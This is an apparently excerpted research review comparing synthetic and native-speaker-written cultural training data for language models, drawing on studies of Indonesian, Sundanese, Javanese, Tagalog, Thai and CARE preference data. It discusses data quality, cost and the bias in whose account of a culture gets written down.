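The comparison with random seeds is the most useful because both sets of examples came from Wikipedia seeds and the same writing process. Practice with the question formats therefore can't explain why C-Mining did better on all four tests, so the choice of outside text evidently matters. On CulturalBench and BLEnD, training on the random-seed examples made the model slightly worse than before, so basing examples on outside text doesn't alone guarantee an improvement.

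These results don't test whether expansion introduces Western assumptions, because every version of C-Mining's data was expanded in the same way. A direct test would expand one set of seeds by different amounts and count how often Western assumptions appeared. The rival methods don't show a clear pattern either. CultureSPA, in which a model writes new questions and answers them itself, lowered two scores and raised two, while CultureLLM, which only rewords its questions, lowered three.

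*Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual models, offers some evidence against a strong version of the circularity charge. Its developers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand broad cultural themes into detailed subtopics for synthetic regional questions. They report that the cultural data consistently improved results on three tests of regional knowledge. But they also collected regional web documents, so the gain may not come entirely from Gemini's expansion of the themes.

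C-Mining's lead over other methods is less certain than its lead over random seeds. It beat CultureBank by only about eight questions out of 1,228 on the hard version of CulturalBench, although its three-point lead on BLEnD was clearer. Its examples also include the tests' true-or-false and multiple-choice formats, and some of its developers helped create CultureScope and SAGE.

### Whose account is it?

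Outside text reflects the people who write it. Sahu and colleagues looked at which places appear in the cultural content of CulturaX, a large collection of web text. In Arabic, Egypt accounted for 18.7% of the content with a known location and Saudi Arabia for 10.8%, while Jordan was not among the top five. In Spanish, Spain accounted for 31.5% and Mexico for 13.5%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Searching in the local language therefore helps with the bias towards English, but can replace it with a bias towards whichever country dominates that language online.

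CultureBank has a different slant because its hashtags attract people who have encountered an unfamiliar culture. Their comments can be accurate and useful to a traveller, but they focus on what surprises visitors. Wang and colleagues found that models often describe a group as outsiders would, and training on such comments could reinforce this tendency. Shi and colleagues recommend recording whose perspective each description represents. They also report that their human judges found it hard to say which answers were more culturally aware, partly because the judges didn't belong to the groups in question.

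Linking each example to its source would let readers see who made a claim and whether the generator changed it, but it wouldn't help with practices that nobody has written about online. Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban practices in India over those of rural and minority communities. Searching in Assamese instead of English won't turn up a village's wedding customs if no article describes them.

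## How does synthetic data compare with data written by people from the culture?

Someone who grew up in a village can describe its weddings even if no web page does, so text by local people is the natural standard for judging synthetic data. An ideal comparison would have people and a model write about the same topics, train one of two identical models on each set of text, and test both on independent questions. The studies that come closest each lack one of these parts. Yao and colleagues, for example, found almost no difference between CAReDiO's data and CultureData on four of five tests, but people may not have written all of CultureData.

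### The same topics, two kinds of writer

Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, compared question-answer data written by native speakers of Indonesian and Sundanese with data generated by GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in late 2023. Sundanese has about 34 million speakers, mostly in West Java, but models have far less text to learn from in Sundanese than in Indonesian.

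Twelve people, six for Indonesian and six for Sundanese, wrote multiple-choice questions about 750 concepts related to food, places, culture, history and activities. In each language, two people covered each concept, which gave about 1,500 questions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about the same concepts directly in both languages. It also adapted questions from an English test into Indonesian, and Google's translation software turned those into Sundanese. The table shows how much of the synthetic data was error-free.

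| Method | Questions, Indonesian | Questions, Sundanese | Answer options, Indonesian | Answer options, Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 68.7% | 51.0% | 93.0% | 58.7% |
| Adapted from English | 75.3% | 15.2% | 62.7% | 38.6% |

Typing mistakes counted as errors and accounted for more than half of the faulty Indonesian questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote directly. The Sundanese faults were more serious. In nearly a third of cases, the answer options were in the wrong language, usually Indonesian.

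These figures reflect language more than culture. The cultural difference was clearer in the content of the questions. Given the concept of crackers, local writers wrote questions about particular kinds, such as *kerupuk rambak*, while GPT-4 Turbo generated one about the usual main ingredient. When it adapted English questions, it often used the Komodo dragon as the local replacement for foreign concepts such as the beaver. The human-written questions also contained more distinct words (8,596 against 6,677), probably in large part because there were about a third more questions.

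Language models generally found GPT-4 Turbo's questions easier than the human ones, so a model-written test can make models look more knowledgeable than they are. The multiple-choice format has the same effect. GPT-4 Turbo answered about 90% of the human-written Indonesian questions correctly when given the options, but only 75% of a sample of 100 without them. Most of its wrong answers were too general and not specific to Indonesia.

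### Newer generators

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) made a similar comparison for Sundanese and Javanese with six models. Each item was a four-sentence story with a correct and an incorrect ending. Local writers and models wrote about the same 12 topics, including weddings, farming and death. The researchers also had native speakers correct machine translations of existing Indonesian stories.

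Two native speakers then judged 50 stories from each source. The table shows the percentage that both considered correct or culturally relevant.

| Source | Correct, Sundanese | Relevant, Sundanese | Correct, Javanese | Relevant, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local writers | 100 | 96 | 100 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 96 | 96 | 68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86 | 92 | 92 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 70 | 54 | 44 |
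| Gemma 2 27B | 42 | 78 | 76 | 54 |
| Command R+ | 28 | 46 | 70 | 52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Corrected translations | 100 | 14 | 100 | 18 |

The two best models matched local writers on cultural relevance but made more mistakes. The writers' perfect scores are partly due to filtering. A second writer had to pick the correct ending of each story, and the researchers discarded stories where that person chose wrongly, which removed 71 of 600 Javanese stories and 5 of 600 Sundanese ones. The models' stories were not filtered this way, so GPT-4o's 96% in Javanese is a better result than it seems.

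Smaller languages and dialects remain a problem for synthetic data. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) tested nine models on Bavarian. Many models wrote good English and Standard German, but even the best Bavarian, from GPT-4o mini, was not of high quality.

The choice of generator also matters. In *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026), a native speaker rated training examples in Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines. The speaker scored 50 examples from each of three models on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

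| Generator | Fluency | Cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 | 4.22 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.80 | 2.74 |

GPT-4o mini wrote more fluently than Aya Expanse but was less accurate about Filipino culture, so a developer can't judge a model's cultural accuracy by its fluency. The ratings come from one person, who was also one of the researchers, but Gemma's lead is large.

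Larger models were not reliably better generators. Miranda and colleagues scored ten models as generators in six other languages, using a measure that combined the quality of their data with the performance of models trained on it. Gemma 3 4B scored higher on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Generators also tended to do better in languages with more text on the web. This suggests that synthetic data works least well in the languages with the least human data, though six languages are too few to be sure.

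### Which data trains better models?

Pranida and colleagues trained XLM-R, a small language model, to choose the right ending of a story. It reached 72.7% accuracy when trained on GPT-4o's stories and 69.4% when trained on uncorrected machine translations. Llama's stories gave 72.0%, although the raters had accepted only about 55% of them as correct, so a model can evidently learn this task from data with many mistakes. But Mixtral's stories gave only 54.9%, not much better than guessing.

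The researchers used the human-written stories only for testing, so the experiment compares synthetic data with translation but not with human writing. The test also favored the synthetic data, because the models that generated it and the local writers worked from the same list of topics. On translated test stories, training on translations worked about as well as training on synthetic data, or better.

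Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025), in *WangchanThaiInstruct*, trained models on text by native speakers. Their collection has 35,014 pairs of Thai instructions and answers about law, medicine, finance and retail. Writers worked from Thai websites, and specialists checked the facts in the professional fields. The researchers kept the total amount of training data equal, for example by comparing 10,000 translated examples with 5,000 translated and 5,000 Thai-written ones. One of the translated sets was Alpaca, which a language model had originally written in English. Models trained on the Thai-written data did better on held-out questions from the same collection and on other tests.

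This is good evidence for native writing, but the weaker data was both synthetic and translated, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports that training on translated prompts gives much better results when a model has reworked them after translation. A model that wrote directly in Thai might therefore have come closer to the human writers. Much of the Thai material also concerns professional facts, such as building permits, rather than manners or values.

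Miranda and colleagues found almost no difference between training models on 10,000 publicly available Tagalog examples and on 10,000 generated by GPT-4o mini. The models scored 47.2 and 47.7, respectively, on FilBench, a test of Filipino language and culture. But about 80% of the public pool came from a dataset that was partly synthetic. Training on data made mainly with Gemma 3 27B raised the score to 49.5, so changing the generator made more difference than switching from public data to GPT-4o mini's.

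### Letting native speakers choose the answers

People can also contribute by judging text that models write. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers selected some from existing datasets and wrote others. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture.

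The main training method, direct preference optimisation, uses the best answer y⁺ and the worst answer y⁻ to each question x. It minimises the average of

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is its untrained copy, β is a constant and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Models supply nearly all the wording, and people supply the ranking. Picking the best of nine answers can add at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of outside information.

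The table averages the results for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o scored their answers out of 10 by comparing them with reference answers.

| Training | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| CARE, native speakers' preferences | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |
| CARE, the model's own preferences | 4.25 | 5.58 | 3.55 |
| UltraFeedback, general questions, AI preferences | 4.18 | 5.35 | – |
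| HelpSteer3, general questions, human preferences | – | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| CARE, copying the reference answers | 3.74 | 4.57 | 2.76 |

Training on native speakers' preferences gave the best average score in every language. But training on the model's own preferences on the same material achieved about 70% of the gain, so much of the benefit didn't depend on human judgment. The subject of the questions also seems to matter, since training on HelpSteer3's human preferences on general questions slightly lowered the cultural scores.

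Training the chatbot to copy the reference answers lowered its average score in all three languages, even though people had written most of those answers. Evidently, text isn't good training material just because a person wrote it. A few hundred answers in an unfamiliar style may disrupt how a chatbot usually responds more than they add to its knowledge.

A role-play prompt could not replace the preference training. It raised the untrained models' average across the three languages from 4.19 to 4.26, while the trained models reached 4.63 with the same prompt. As another control, Guo and colleagues trained models only on pairs about other cultures. Adding pairs about the local culture raised Llama's score from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic. The untrained Llama scored only 3.78 in Chinese, so pairs about other cultures apparently produced most of the Chinese gain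 but none of the Arabic one.

The test is not fully independent, because its questions came from the same collection and its judge, GPT-4o, was one of the nine models whose answers could become training examples. However, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings, and the trained models also improved on most parts of two outside tests.

The gains were smallest for models with little cultural knowledge, and Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training needs some existing knowledge to work. CARE raised Llama 3.1 8B's Japanese score from 2.63 to 3.11. A version with extensive further training on Japanese text scored 5.69 before CARE and 6.01 after. Large amounts of Japanese text thus helped far more than several hundred human judgments.

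### How much cultural material is already there?

Developers might not need new data if their existing datasets contained enough about culture. Sahu and colleagues used the language model Command A to estimate the share of cultural examples in several datasets.

| Dataset | Main source or use | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|
| Aya | Prompts by volunteers in many languages | 68% |
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 65% |
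| PRISM | Conversations and ratings by people in many countries | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | Prompts with AI preferences | 18% |
| Dolci | Instruction training, partly synthetic | 12% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning exercises, partly synthetic | 0.8% |

The share is much lower in the datasets for later training, largely because they focus on mathematics, code and science. The figures measure subject matter, not accuracy, and the model processed only the prompts in these later datasets.

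They also depend heavily on the definition of culture. When Guo and colleagues searched Aya by hand for CARE, they kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. They may have used a different version of the dataset, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Command A also counted translation requests and passing references to currency or food.

Sahu and colleagues compared Command A with native speakers, who often disagreed with one another. They also gave it 100 prompts from each of four cultural tests, and it chose the expected category for 68% to 100% of them. This second check is partly circular, because Command A's instructions included examples from the same four tests.

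Fine-tuning on only the cultural part of a general dataset barely helped. Adding cultural labels to the training data raised scores on NormAd by 8 points, but this gain depended on the prompt. When the models had to reason before answering, the version trained with labels scored 3.9 points lower than the one trained without them.

### The cost and limits of human data

Putri and colleagues spent just over $3,000 on about 3,000 human-written questions, or roughly a dollar each. At that rate, a collection as large as CulturePark's 41,000 examples would cost about $41,000. A university group might struggle to pay this, but it is a small sum for a leading AI company. The cost depends heavily on wages. Pranida and colleagues paid each of their four workers 1.25 million rupiah, or roughly $80, for about eight days' work, while the Chinese and Arab annotators for CARE earned $18 an hour.

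Paying people to write data doesn't always bring in a broad range of writers. Eleven of the 12 people who wrote the Indonesian and Sundanese questions came from Java and one came from Bali, although Indonesia has more than 700 languages. Nine people did most of the work on CARE. Those who wrote new questions had experience abroad and looked for ideas in posts about culture shock, so their questions may favour the same surprising differences that fill CultureBank.

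People don't know everything about their own culture either. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which CARE questions they could answer without looking anything up. They knew 87% to 100% of the answers about social norms and everyday life, but only 20% of those about Arabic language and proverbs and 17% of those about specific Japanese things and people. Web searches about norms and everyday life returned some of the least useful pages. Local writers can supply that missing information, although GPT-4o already scored between 7.7 and 9.0 on these questions when it graded its own answers.

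Human data can also leave out disagreement. CARE excludes highly controversial topics and aims for answers that reflect a broad consensus, which helps to explain why its raters agreed so closely. Agreement was lower on the harder material in *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), which covers Indonesian questions that require several facts. Two annotators' agreement on the quality of comparison questions was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

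Human writers may also use AI. Putri and colleagues asked their writers to avoid language models and web searches as much as possible, but such a request is hard to enforce. If a writer pastes in a chatbot's answer, a synthetic example is labeled as human-written, which makes a comparison between the two kinds of data less reliable.

### When models draft and local people correct

In the Javanese and Sundanese study, one native speaker corrected the language of the translated stories and replaced names, buildings and food with local ones, without changing what the stories were about. A second native speaker checked the result. The corrected stories were fluent and free of errors, but fewer than one in five was culturally relevant.

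Correcting synthetic data may also have little effect on test results. Putri and colleagues found that cleaning the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote changed models' scores only slightly. Many of the errors were typing mistakes, and a capable model can still understand a question that contains them.

Careful editing is difficult at scale. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), the researchers checked and edited every conversation a model drafted, which produced a final set of 48. *No Shortcuts to Culture* has 22,164 questions, too many to check by hand, so a judge model assessed them. Its judgments matched people's more often for good questions than for bad ones, which limits its use as a filter.

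A compromise is to have people rate a sample of the synthetic data and train a program to imitate their ratings. Pranida and colleagues did this with 600 ratings. Their filter was right only 68% of the time and kept 1,220 of 12,000 synthetic stories. XLM-R scored 70.4% after training on the stories that were kept, compared with 72.5% after training on the full set. That is a small loss for using a tenth of the data, but a random tenth might have done as well.

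Local people could probably contribute more by choosing the subjects before a model starts writing. When GPT-4o wrote Sundanese stories from a list of local topics and a few localised examples, the stories were as culturally relevant as those by local writers. One in five contained a mistake, but an editor who speaks Sundanese can fix a wrong ending more easily than add a missing custom to a finished story.
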